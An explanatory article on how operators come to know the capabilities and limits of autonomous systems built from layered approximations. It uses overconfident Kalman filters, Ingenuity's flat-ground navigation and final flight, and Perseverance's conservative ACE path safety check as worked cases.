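# How operators come to understand the capabilities and limits of autonomous systems built from layered approximations

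## The layers of approximation and what an operator can know

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses at least some of its own actions based on what its sensors measure. Examples include Mars rovers, driverless taxis, delivery robots and cars that keep their own lane on a motorway. Almost all of them need people. An operator is anyone who assigns tasks to such a system, supervises it or assists it, such as a mission planner, a safety operator in a test vehicle, a remote assistant or an ordinary driver.

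Operators have to judge what an autonomous system can do before they rely on it, and the system's design makes this hard. No onboard computer can process the world in full detail, so the software uses layers of simplified models. Perception turns sensor data into objects, features or terrain classes. State estimation computes the system's own position, speed and orientation from imperfect measurements. Prediction computes how the vehicle and the things around it will move, and planning chooses actions by searching a simplified model of their consequences. Each layer takes the simplified output of another as its input. The approximations hold in some conditions and fail in others, and the operator rarely sees where they begin to fail.

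Better engineering can move that point but cannot remove it. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited information and computing power. The limit applies to both the machine and its designers, who can plan only for the factors they thought of. As long as the design assumptions match reality, the machine will probably do the task as well as its designers intended. If any assumption fails, that likelihood falls, "often drastically".

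### One robot on rough ground

Suppose an operator sends a four-wheeled robot across a dry riverbed to a marker 200 metres away. The robot carries a camera, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

The perception software of the off-road vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) first reduces the camera image to three types of traversable terrain and labels the rest "unknown". Using only a few classes saves computing time, which matters at speed. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues ran a two-wheeled robot along a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail in Zurich. The robot reached peak speeds above 5 metres per second, and its software refreshed the terrain map 30 times a second. At 5 metres per second, it covers about 17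 centimetres between refreshes. Some other methods update the map only 1.6 times a second, so the robot would travel about three metres on an old map.

The short list works only in conditions like those the developers prepared for. The perception software in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* is sensitive to changes in light and can struggle with some vegetation, and the researchers took their published examples from areas where it performed well. That is a fair way to demonstrate a planner, which was their purpose, but a reader who judges the whole vehicle by those examples will overestimate it.

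The next layer, state estimation, commonly assumes that the wheels grip, so that one turn of a wheel moves the robot forward by one circumference. The robot cannot measure slip directly, but it can easily count wheel turns. This assumption causes little error on firm ground, but in loose sand the wheels spin and the computed position runs ahead of the real one. Other machines rely on different simplifications. The navigation software of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, for example, treated the ground below as flat.

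The prediction layer then works out what would happen if the robot took a given path. A typical simplification is to use a single friction value for each terrain class, because the robot cannot measure the grip of ground its wheels have not yet touched. That value is wrong when rain or frost changes how the surface behaves. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, uses braking on ice to separate two faults that people often confuse. An incorrect world model contradicts the facts, while an incomplete one may contain only correct facts but lack something the decision needs, such as the temperature of the road. Checking the stored facts would therefore not reveal that a model is incomplete.

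Planning is the last layer. If the robot can pick one of five steering angles every half second and plans ten seconds ahead, it faces 20 decisions and about 95 trillion possible sequences. Value iteration, an exact method, must repeatedly work through every combination of situation and action until its results settle. Israelsen and colleagues explain that mobile robots therefore commonly use approximate methods, many of which consider only situations reachable from the present one. A popular choice, Monte Carlo tree search, samples possible sequences and gives better answers the longer it runs. When time is short, it can miss a good route, particularly one that begins with an unpromising detour.

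### What a Kalman filter's error estimate describes

Most state estimators output an estimate of their own error, a difference from the other layers that matters to operators. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the robot's position from its motion and correcting that prediction with a new measurement.

The filter calculates its basic error estimate from the errors assumed for its two inputs, regardless of how far those inputs disagree. Suppose the prediction puts the robot 10.0 metres from its start, with a typical error of 20 centimetres, and the lidar gives 10.1 metres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, so the lidar counts four times as much as the prediction. The combined estimate is 10.08 metres, with an error of 8.9 centimetres. If the lidar gives 14.0 metres instead, the four-metre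 gap suggests that something is badly wrong, yet the filter combines the two figures to 13.2 metres and again gives an error of 8.9 centimetres. Engineers can add a separate test that rejects wild measurements.

The figure therefore describes the true error only while the assumptions hold. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, accept that a correctly tuned filter can "know" its error statistics if engineers have validated its model against simulations with a known truth and against real sensor data. According to *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), modelling errors can always bias an estimate, so most practical systems aim for at least "covariance consistency". The covariance, which is the filter's estimate of its expected squared error, is consistent if it is at least as large as the true mean squared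 error, though ideally it is not much larger.

Recent measurements suggest that widely available filters fall far short of this standard. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, examined four filters that combine lidar with inertial data to track a ground vehicle's position, using 67 recorded tracks from two datasets. On the dataset rich in landmarks, the filters estimated their errors at millimetres but were off by centimetres. On the one with few landmarks, they estimated their errors at centimetres, and each filter lost track of its position completely on at least 21 of 55 tracks. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter estimated its error at centimetres when its position was off by kilometres.

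Rønning and colleagues then varied the filters' settings on fixed tracks to find the cause. The reported error depended mainly on the settings, much as in the calculation above, and hardly at all on how well the measurements fitted. The filters were set up as if each lidar scan carried more new information than it did. The reported covariances were between two and seven orders of magnitude too small, a range so wide that a single correction factor is unlikely to fix them. The study covers only the position estimates of four filters of one type, so it does not show that every Kalman filter has this problem. It does show that a precise-looking error figure is not evidence that anyone has checked it.

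Standard benchmarks help explain why such errors persist, because they score the estimated position but not the reported uncertainty. Two filters that are both wrong by 2 centimetres get the same score, even if one reports an uncertainty of 2 centimetres and the other reports 2 millimetres.

A false error figure can also make the position estimate worse. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes how the reported error shrinks faster than the true error in filters that approximate curved relationships with straight lines. The filter then gives new measurements too little weight and corrects its estimate less. In some cases a more precise sensor leads to a larger error, the opposite of what an operator would expect.

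Software can detect some broken assumptions. In a simulation in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), a filter that assumed constant velocity tracked a target moving at 35 metres per second. When the target braked to 5 metres per second, and again when it accelerated, a running comparison of predictions and measurements moved outside its permitted range. Rønning and colleagues propose running two filters side by side. If the filters disagree by more than their reported errors allow, at least one of those errors is too small. Agreement doesn't show that the reported errors are correct, because both filters may share the same fault.

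### How one layer's error becomes the next layer's input

Back in the riverbed, the sun is low and pebbles lie scattered over a patch of sand. (The figures here are invented.) The perception software scores the patch as 55 per cent likely to be gravel and 45 per cent likely to be sand, but passes on only the word "gravel", without the probabilities. The state estimator assumes good grip and counts three metres of wheel travel, but the wheels have slipped and the robot has moved only two. The planned route passes a boulder with half a metre of clearance and turns left just beyond it. When the robot draws level with the boulder, the camera can no longer see it. The robot turns a metre too early and hits the boulder.

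The planner computed the clearance correctly, but from a position that was wrong by twice that distance, and the error figure attached to the position did not indicate the problem. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots that work close to people. They argue that a positive predicted safety margin can mislead when perception is uncertain, so engineers should check confidence estimates against observed accuracy.

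The layers also differ in which simplifications they can tolerate. Sparrow and colleagues see no reason to expect that a simplification harmless to reasoning will be equally harmless to the choice of action. For example, confusing gravel with sand can ruin a calculation of braking distance even though it does not affect a map of obstacles. When something goes wrong, an operator cannot tell from the robot's behaviour alone which layer was at fault. An operator who sees the robot hit the boulder may blame its vision system when the cause was wheel slip, and may then confidently send it into the next patch of sand once the light improves.

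Engineers can reduce the loss at each hand-over. The bicycle robot's software computes a confidence score for every pixel and weights the pixels by these scores when it builds the terrain map, so a doubtful label counts for less. Jenelten and colleagues note that the most common score, the probability that the network assigns to its top-ranked class, often stays high when the image contains something absent from the training data. They instead used a score based on how well the software can reconstruct the image features it started from.

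One learned system that merged local navigation and control failed up to ten times less often in simulation than designs that kept the two apart. Merging two layers removes a point where information gets lost, but an operator can then no longer inspect that point to see what went wrong.

### Competence and trust

Israelsen and colleagues define a machine's competencies as the skills and behaviours an evaluator expects it to have if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Competence is thus the ability to do a given task to a stated standard in given conditions. The definition needs to include the standard because a robot that delivers nine parcels in ten may be competent to deliver doughnuts but not blood samples.

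The error boundary separates the situations a system handles correctly from those it does not. Its location depends on where the approximations fail, so it need not match any distinction a person would draw. For example, the robot in the riverbed might cope with sand at noon but fail on it in the evening.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and terrain, in which a system is designed to work. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* collects six definitions from the literature on automated vehicles, ranging from the conditions a system is designed for to everything it can meet on the road. The difference matters in practice because a system can fail in conditions it was designed for, which means the error boundary can run through the design domain.

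A mental model is what an operator believes about how a system works and when it will succeed or fail. It is the operator's own approximation, and it may begin to form before a robot has demonstrated anything, because Pagliarani and colleagues observe that a robot's appearance can shape expectations. They also distinguish trust, a state of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine in a given context. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual competence. An operator who relies on a system beyond its competence overtrusts it, and one who withholds tasks it would have done well, or keeps interrupting it, undertrusts it.

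Engineers also call a system's confidence reports "calibrated" if, for example, the tasks it gives 80 per cent confidence succeed about 80 per cent of the time.

### Gravel and sand

An operator may learn little from a good record. In an invented example, a robot succeeds on 97 per cent of gravel crossings and 40 per cent of sand crossings, and 90 per cent of its crossings are on gravel. Its average success rate is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 40, or 91.3 per cent.

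| Surface | Crossings | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 900 | 873 | 27 |
| Sand | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 913 | 87 |

An operator who relies on the average success rate will trust the robot too little on gravel and far too much on sand, which accounts for a tenth of the crossings but more than two thirds of the failures. The average also changes from site to site. Where half the crossings are on sand, the same robot with the same software succeeds 68.5 per cent of the time.

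Most operators lack the table and have only their own observations, say 20 crossings on gravel, all successful. If the failure rate on gravel is *p* and the crossings are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the operator can exclude only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The record is consistent with the true rate of 3 per cent, but also with 10 per cent. Lowering the limit to 3 per cent would take about 99 successes in a row, and a robot that fails 3 per cent of the time would complete such a run only about once in twenty attempts.

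The operator has learned nothing about sand, because 20 successes on gravel are compatible with any failure rate on sand from zero to 100 per cent. Watching a random sample of 20 crossings would help a little, but it would include only about two on sand, and there is a 12 per cent chance that it would include none.

The example also shows that calibrated reports can be of little use. If the robot gave 91 per cent confidence before every crossing, its reports would be calibrated, since about 91 per cent of the crossings do succeed, but they would be useless for deciding which crossing to attempt. A useful report must also distinguish safer crossings from riskier ones. For the doubtful patch in the riverbed, a planner that received only the label "gravel" would compute a 97 per cent chance of success, whereas one that received the scores of 55 and 45 per cent, and could rely on them, would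 compute about 71 per cent.

Even dividing the terrain into gravel and sand assumes that the operator knows which distinction matters. If the software fails in long shadows but copes with both surfaces at midday, a careful log of gravel and sand crossings will group the evidence by the wrong variable.

### Performance and competence

An operator who has watched a human driver make 20 clean crossings on gravel can reasonably expect some competence from that driver on sand. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) argues that people make the same kind of inference about machines, where it fails. He gives the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that would also know where the baby was in the picture and how to hold a bottle for it. The program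 had no such knowledge and might have given the same label to a collage of baby parts.

The example is dated, because software of the kind that guides the bicycle robot now labels images pixel by pixel. The argument does not depend on the example, though, and Brooks made it again in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). People generalise from one performance to a wider competence because this works for other people, whose abilities come in familiar clusters. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, which quotes the 2017 essay, Brooks says that the skills people use to generalise this way "break down completely" when the performer is an AI program, whose competence may be narrower than any person's would be.

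Help from people also makes a system's abilities harder to judge. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* points out that most successful systems have a person in the loop who makes up for their failures, such as the owner who moves a robot vacuum cleaner when it gets stuck. Someone who sees only the clean floor will think the robot cleaned it without help.

Brooks draws on long experience and examples rather than measurements, so his claim that observers usually overestimate machines "wildly" is best read as an informed opinion. His logical argument is stronger. An observer can infer something about driving on sand from the 20 gravel crossings only if the two abilities are linked. The observer already knows a good deal about that link in human drivers, but for a stack of approximations has to learn about it from the design or from tests on sand.

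### Why exhaustive testing cannot supply the missing knowledge

Engineers can learn the limits of a simple system by testing it. An anti-lock brake, for example, compares one easily understood signal with a threshold, and engineers can test it across its whole range. Sparrow and colleagues explain that this method stops working as machines take in more kinds of data and build their own models of the world, because the number of combinations of inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions grows too fast. Engineers call this state-space explosion. Even if 12 conditions, such as slope, moisture, light and load, had only four settings each, fewer than in real terrain, they would make 16.8 million combinations. At one minute per test, testing every combination once would take about 32 years.

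Testers can sample situations, as pollsters sample voters, but a sample supports a conclusion about the whole only if the tester knows how often each situation occurs in use. For autonomous systems, those frequencies are likely to be unknown. In the invented example, a test team that did not know the share of sand at the customer's site could not say whether the robot would succeed 91 per cent of the time or 68 per cent. Traditional statistical designs also rely on fairly regular behaviour between the tested points. In autonomous systems, a small change of input can produce a large change of output, so success at two light levels does not guarantee success at a level in between.

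Testing for rare failures also takes a very large number of runs. To show by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million runs, a team would need about three million runs without one. Sparrow and colleagues note that makers of explosives and other energetic materials meet similar targets by analysis, building an argument from everything they know about how the device works. Analysis is harder for autonomous systems because no theory predicts which problems will be easy. Engineers know in advance that fast targets are easy for motion-detecting radar and stationary ones are hard, but nobody has a comparable guide for a robot that combines a camera, a lidar and several learned models.

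Unstructured environments make these problems worse because no one can list everything in them. Brooks contrasts roads, which have tumbleweed, blizzards and flying sheets of styrofoam, with chess, where enough computing power overcame the special cases because no unexpected piece can appear on the board. He concludes that engineers should limit where and how people use their systems.

That advice again raises the problem of describing the operational design domain. Osborne and Hawkins warn that a complete description of an open environment may be intractable. They recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where safety analysis shows it is needed. The detail needed depends on the machine. In their example of moisture, rain may matter because it makes the ground slippery or because it blurs a camera lens, and designers cannot tell which until they have chosen the tyres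 and the camera. They also consider it inevitable that a system will at some point be outside its defined domain. An operator told only "not in heavy rain" does not know whether to worry about a floor that is still wet an hour later or about drops on the lens when the floor is dry.

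## The Ingenuity helicopter and its flat-ground assumption

Some operators know where a system's model departs from reality because they designed the model. Håvard Grip, chief pilot of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, also led the work on its guidance, navigation and control at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kilograms, had rotors 1.2 metres across and travelled to Mars on the underside of the Perseverance rover. NASA planned up to five test flights over 30 days in 2021, but Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years.

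A radio signal took about 15 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer the helicopter from Earth as it flew. Grip told Science News that planning flights was the biggest part of his job as a pilot, because the team planned every manoeuvre on Earth. The helicopter then flew the route by itself, and the team waited hours for the results. They had to predict mistakes before each flight because they could not correct them during it.

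### How the software measured movement

Mars has no satellite navigation and no magnetic field strong enough for a compass. Ingenuity carried an inertial unit, a laser rangefinder that measured the distance to the ground, and a black-and-white camera that pointed straight down and took 30 images a second. A small inertial unit's errors add up quickly, so the software used the camera to correct them.

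Grip, Lam and colleagues describe the method, called MAVeN, in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*. The software takes a base image and selects up to 252 high-contrast points in it, such as the edges of pebbles. It works out each point's position by extending the line of sight from the camera to an assumed ground plane. In each later image, it compares where the points appear with where the inertial measurements predict they should, and a Kalman filter uses the difference to correct the estimated motion. Delaune (2021) reports in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* that the software starts again with a new base image three times a second, which makes it less sensitive to slopes.

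Assuming flat ground solves a problem with using one camera. A slow flight close to the ground and a fast flight high above it can shift the points in the image by the same amount, so the software needs to know how far away the points are. The Robot Report explains that a common solution is to estimate the position of every point along with the robot's own motion, but that Ingenuity did not need such a map and had limited computing power. If all the points lie on one flat surface, a single laser measurement gives the distance to all of them. MAVeN adds only six numbers to what the filter has to estimate, however many points it tracks. It also works while the helicopter hovers, when many other methods lose accuracy. *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* gives lower risk and lower development cost as further reasons for the limited design.

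Before launch, Grip and colleagues listed two main disadvantages of the helicopter's navigation method, sensitivity to rough terrain and a gradual drift in position and heading. They called these an "acceptable tradeoff" for a demonstration because accuracy would decline gradually. They planned to fly only over ground whose height varied by about a tenth of the flight height, or half a metre at the planned height of 5 metres. Few operators are given such a specific limit on when an approximation is safe.

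### From uneven ground to a wrong heading

Suppose the helicopter flies straight ahead, 10 metres above the ground, across a slope that rises to its left. (The figures are invented.) The ground five metres to the left is 9 metres below the camera, and the ground five metres to the right is 11 metres below. Nearer points cross the image faster, so the points on the left move about 22 per cent faster than those on the right.

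Over flat ground, the left side of the image would move faster than the right if the helicopter were turning right, so the software attributes part of the difference to a right turn. The gyroscopes register no turn, but they drift too, so the filter gives the camera some weight. The control system then steers left to cancel a turn that never happened. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes the same effect, in which the software wrongly computes that the helicopter is veering and its correction turns the helicopter off course.

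The helicopter could not detect this error because it had no outside reference for its heading or horizontal position. The software stored an image shortly before each touchdown so that the team could later compare it with known terrain and find out where the helicopter was.

The earlier a heading error occurs, the further it takes the helicopter off course. On a straight flight of 625 metres, an error of 7.8 degrees from the start would put the helicopter about 85 metres to one side of its target. An error that grew steadily from zero to 7.8 degrees would put it about 42 metres off.

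### Flight 9

Those figures match the length and final heading error of Flight 9, on 5 July 2021. On earlier flights the team had kept to largely flat terrain and avoided flying over a crater. Flight 9 crossed Séítah, a sandy region that would have been hard for the rover to drive through. The helicopter dipped into an eroded crater, continued over sloping and undulating ground, and climbed to a plain on the far side. It covered 625 metres, more than twice its design range, in 2 minutes 46 seconds.

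NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*, which Grip co-wrote, explains that the flat-ground assumption was part of the algorithm and that the team could not change it when planning a flight, but they could simulate its effects. The simulator described in *HeliCAT-DARTS* (Leake, Grip and colleagues, 2024) can load elevation maps made from scans of the Martian surface, generate the images that the camera would take, and pass them to the actual flight software. Because the software treats the simulated hills as flat ground, the simulation shows the resulting navigation error before it can happen on Mars.

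The team had used this tool since the design stage. In one set of 247 simulated flights, Grip and colleagues varied the wind, the air density, the sensor errors and the terrain, which they deliberately made rougher than they expected. Every flight touched down within the limits of the landing gear, including a horizontal speed of at most half a metre per second. They also reported that the wind data lacked fast gusts, so the simulation tended to underestimate how far the helicopter would tilt.

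For Flight 9, the team slowed the helicopter as it entered the crater. This lengthened the flight but reduced early heading errors, which would have had the most distance to grow. The team also adjusted navigation parameters that they had never needed to change before, and chose a landing zone with a 50-metre radius, much larger than earlier ones. The helicopter landed about 47 metres from the centre of the zone.

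### What the 47 metres say about the predictions

The helicopter landed inside the zone with three metres to spare. NASA's account does not give the landing error that the simulations predicted, so the result cannot be compared with it directly. The zone's radius is only an indirect guide to the predicted error, since the available terrain may also have influenced the radius.

Delaune's figures for the first 13 flights include a position error of 38.5 metres for Flight 9, less than the 47 metres that NASA reported. The two figures may measure different things, because a helicopter can land away from the centre of a zone for reasons other than navigation error.

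| Flight | Distance (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Position error (m) | Position error as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 266 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 215 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 160 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 625 | 7.8 | 38.5 | 6.2% |
| 11 | 385 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 5.2% |
| 12 | 450 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 3.5% |

Before Flight 9, the worst drift was 2.8 per cent of the distance flown. An operator relying on that record would have expected an error of about 17 metres, and the helicopter would have landed outside a circle drawn with double that margin, a 35-metre radius. The team's 50-metre radius allowed for a drift of 8 per cent. Their knowledge of the flat-ground assumption therefore gave them a better estimate than the flight record could have.

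The margin was still thin. If the team had sized the circle to contain 99 landings in 100, with errors equally likely in every direction, a landing 47 metres or more from the centre would occur only about once in 60 flights. One landing is not enough to tell whether the team sized the circle less cautiously than that, the simulations underestimated the drift, or the team was unlucky.

They were more clearly right about the kind of error to expect. Almost all of the position error was sideways, as a wrong heading would produce, and Delaune reports that the velocity estimates stayed accurate and the flight was smooth. Grip and colleagues had found the same pattern in outdoor tests on Earth. When they pushed the system beyond its normal limits, it lost accuracy mainly in horizontal position, which matters less for stable flight than velocity does. A helicopter that drifts off course can still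 land gently if its velocity estimates are accurate and the ground where it comes down is safe.

### Planning around the drift, then reducing it

For the next year and a half, the team managed the problem by choosing routes and landing zones. NASA's *Balancing Risks in the 'Séítah' Region* describes the team's choice before Flight 24, in April 2022, when the helicopter was on its way back across Séítah. One long flight out of the region would have taken 170 seconds and overheated the motors. Two medium flights would have been short enough, but the first would have ended inside Séítah, where safe landing zones were small. The team instead chose a 47-metre hop followed by a long flight to flatter ground. A short flight builds up little drift, so the helicopter could land within the zone already chosen for Flight 23.

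A software update in late 2022 addressed the flat-ground assumption itself by giving the helicopter digital elevation maps of Jezero Crater, which helped the software distinguish changes in ground height from the helicopter's own movements. The update also added hazard avoidance, which used the camera to find the safest visible landing spot. Flight 34, an 18-second hop that November, was the first with the new software. NASA expected the greater accuracy to let pilots aim for smaller landing zones.

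*Ingenuity Third Year Extended Mission* (Golombek, 2024) reports that the update also let the team choose landing zones with rocks in them, as long as there were safe areas a few metres across. On the river delta and in the channel beyond it, they mostly chose soil-covered valleys, some with sand ripples. Such ground has few rocks to damage the landing gear, but it also gives the camera fewer points to track. The elevation maps did not help with this, because MAVeN still needed visible detail on the ground.

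### Flight 72

By early 2024 the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with little surface detail. At a briefing in December 2024, reported by SpaceNews, the chief engineer Travis Brown said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the range of past flights. On Flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity had no safe mode in which it could wait for instructions, so it responded to any serious fault by landing where it was. It touched down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit, but appeared undamaged.

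Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a vertical hop to check the helicopter and determine its location. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took photographs, then began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough points to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

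If the camera supplied no useful corrections for 12 seconds, an error of two-thirds of a degree in the estimated tilt would produce a speed error of half a metre per second, which was the landing gear's limit. (This is a rough calculation from Martian gravity, not a finding of the investigation.) The software also stopped using the camera about a metre above the ground on every landing, as a precaution against dust, so it could not correct a wrong speed just before touchdown.

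Engineers from JPL and the aircraft maker AeroVironment concluded that the helicopter most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast. The impact tipped it so abruptly that the spinning blades bent beyond their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the demand for power cut off communications. Grip told CBS News in *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs for follow-on* (2024) that the slope was probably the steepest Ingenuity had ever landed on.

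The investigators were more certain about how the accident began than about how it ended. The flight data directly show the loss of trackable points, and photographs of disturbed sand indicate a fast sideways landing, but the order in which things broke is less clear. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'The little helicopter that could'*, engineers believed shortly after the accident that the rotors had struck the ground. They later dropped that explanation because all four blades had broken in a similar place, which suggested similar loads. Grip said that several scenarios fitted the data and that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before touchdown. The public findings of December 2024 came from JPL's summary, the briefing and interviews. JPL said that a NASA technical report with the detailed assessment would follow within weeks.

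According to these findings, the flat-ground assumption was at most a contributing factor. Grip gave the root cause as "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". The software depended on both flat ground and visible texture, and the lack of texture was the main problem on Flight 72.

### A misjudged limit or an accepted risk

There is good evidence that the team knowingly accepted risk. The helicopter had completed its planned mission by its fifth flight. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*, Grip said the team was now flying "at higher risk" and might cross less flat terrain that would challenge the navigation algorithm. To manage that risk when planning Flights 9 and 24, the team identified the false assumption, estimated its effects and chose a route or landing zone accordingly.

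The argument that the team misjudged Ingenuity's limits is based on the sandy terrain. JPL says that the camera system was designed for "well-textured (pebbly)" ground, so the team knew that texture mattered. But the published flight plans contain no estimate of the effects of texture comparable to the landing zone estimated for Flight 9. Simulation may also have been less useful for sand than for hills, because orbital images can show hills but not pebbles, and the simulator can reproduce only the surface detail that its users put in.

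Past experience was also a poor guide. The difficulties on Flight 70 seemed normal compared with earlier flights, but the next flight ended in an emergency landing at five times the permitted sideways speed. Over uneven ground, the helicopter lost accuracy gradually, as its designers had described. It drifted but kept a good estimate of its speed. Over bland sand, however, it lost that estimate, which it needed to land safely.

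After Flight 71, the team knew that the ground around the helicopter could make its navigation fail. A short vertical hop was a sensible precaution against drift, as Flight 24 had shown, because drift grows with distance. It gave much less protection against a loss of visible points, because even the shortest flight has to end in a landing. But the alternatives were poor, because the helicopter was already on the sand and any flight would have to begin over it.

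Accepted risk is therefore the better explanation of why the team kept flying over difficult terrain for so long. The evidence is mixed for the last flight. The team knew about the danger, but outsiders cannot tell whether they judged the risk correctly without knowing what odds they estimated.

### Navigation for later Mars helicopters

JPL engineers were working to replace the flat-ground assumption while Ingenuity was still flying. The method Delaune presented in 2021 joins neighbouring points into small triangles and assumes only that each triangle is flat, so the ground as a whole can have any shape. It ran 30 times a second on one core of a phone processor, and the team tested it in outdoor flights on Earth. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) goes further and removes the need for flat ground altogether.

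Delaune's method still tracks visible points, so it would not by itself solve the problem that ended Flight 72. The accident investigators separately recommended navigation systems that can handle terrain with few features. NASA's next Mars helicopters will be the three aircraft of its SkyFall mission, which it plans to launch in November 2028. ExecutiveBiz's *AV Books NASA JPL Contract for 3 SkyFall Mars Helicopters* reports that JPL is developing their algorithms and software, but does not specify how they will navigate.

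## The Perseverance rover and its cautious route planner

Ingenuity kept flying when the ground below did not match its software's assumptions. Perseverance, the six-wheeled, car-sized rover that carried it to Mars, is more cautious, and its route planner rejects some paths that the rover could drive safely. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, a record for any vehicle beyond Earth.

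Nobody can repair a damaged rover on Mars, so rejecting a safe path is a better mistake than accepting an unsafe one. But when the rover stops, operators have to work out whether the ground is impassable or the software was too strict.

### Ranking paths, then checking them

The rover's self-driving system is AutoNav, and its path planner is Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav. ENav uses pairs of camera images to build a height map, a grid with one ground height for each cell. It then generates a branching set of candidate paths and scores each one by adding a penalty for rough ground to the estimated time to the goal.

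A candidate path's cost is quick to compute, but a proper safety check is slow. *MLNav* (2022) explains that ENav therefore does not search for the best path. It sorts the candidates by cost and checks their safety in that order. If the only passable path is last, ENav has to check every other candidate first. If the best safe path ranks below a cut-off, ENav may choose a worse one.

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduces the safety check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. ACE uses an approximation because the rover's processor, which runs at only 133 megahertz, is too slow to work out exactly how the rover would come to rest on rough ground. The wheels hang on jointed arms, so lifting one wheel tilts the body and shifts where the others touch the ground. No general formula gives the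 final pose, so a computer has to guess, correct the guess and repeat.

ACE instead calculates limits that the pose cannot exceed. At regular intervals along a path, it does the following:

1. It draws a rectangle around each wheel, large enough to contain every spot the wheel could touch at any permitted tilt and suspension angle.
2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each rectangle.
3. It puts these heights through the geometry of the suspension. Raising a wheel moves each joint in a predictable direction, so the extreme suspension angles come from the extreme heights. The three wheels on one side give only eight combinations.
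4. It compares the worst results with limits on belly clearance, body tilt, suspension angles and the range of possible heights for each wheel.

One check typically takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on the rover's processor, and complicated terrain does not make it slower. Otsu and colleagues accept that ACE will sometimes label a safe path unsafe, but not the reverse, because a single collision could end the mission.

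### A safe path that fails the check

In a simplified example with invented figures, a rover has one wheel on each side, two metres apart. Its flat belly is 1.2 metres wide and 60 centimetres above level ground, and its operators require 25 centimetres of clearance. The belly passes over a rock 30 centimetres high, while the left wheel rolls along level ground between that rock and another, 40 centimetres high. The true clearance is 60 − 30 = 30 centimetres, so the path is safe.

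The left wheel's rectangle overlaps the taller rock, so ACE allows for a wheel height of anywhere from 0 to 40 centimetres. To find the smallest clearance, it combines the lowest possible body height (both wheels on level ground) with the greatest possible tilt (the left wheel on top of the rock). The sine of that tilt is 40/200, so the tilt is 11.5 degrees. The centre of the belly would then be 58.8 centimetres up, and its lower edge 12 centimetres below that, at 46.8 centimetres. Subtracting the height of the 30-centimetre rock leaves a clearance of 16.8 centimetres, and ACE rejects the path.

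The rover could never be in that pose. If the left wheel did climb the rock, the middle of the body would rise by 20 centimetres and the clearance would be 36.8 centimetres, more than on level ground. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the suspension poses used to calculate their limits may be impossible, and they accept this to keep the calculation simple. Clearance is affected most because ACE computes it last, after uncertainty has accumulated from every earlier step.

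The planner would accept this path if operators lowered the required clearance to 15 centimetres. But ACE is exact on perfectly flat ground, so the planner would then also accept a path over a 45-centimetre rock with a true clearance of 15 centimetres. Operators would be removing a false alarm on one path by reducing the real safety margin on others. Perseverance's team has nevertheless relaxed its limits as the terrain became harder. Verma reports that, after thousands of simulations, the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the required belly clearance to 20 centimetres.

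### What the caution costs

ACE is much less strict than the method used on earlier Mars rovers, which treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius, so the rover could not straddle even a low rock.

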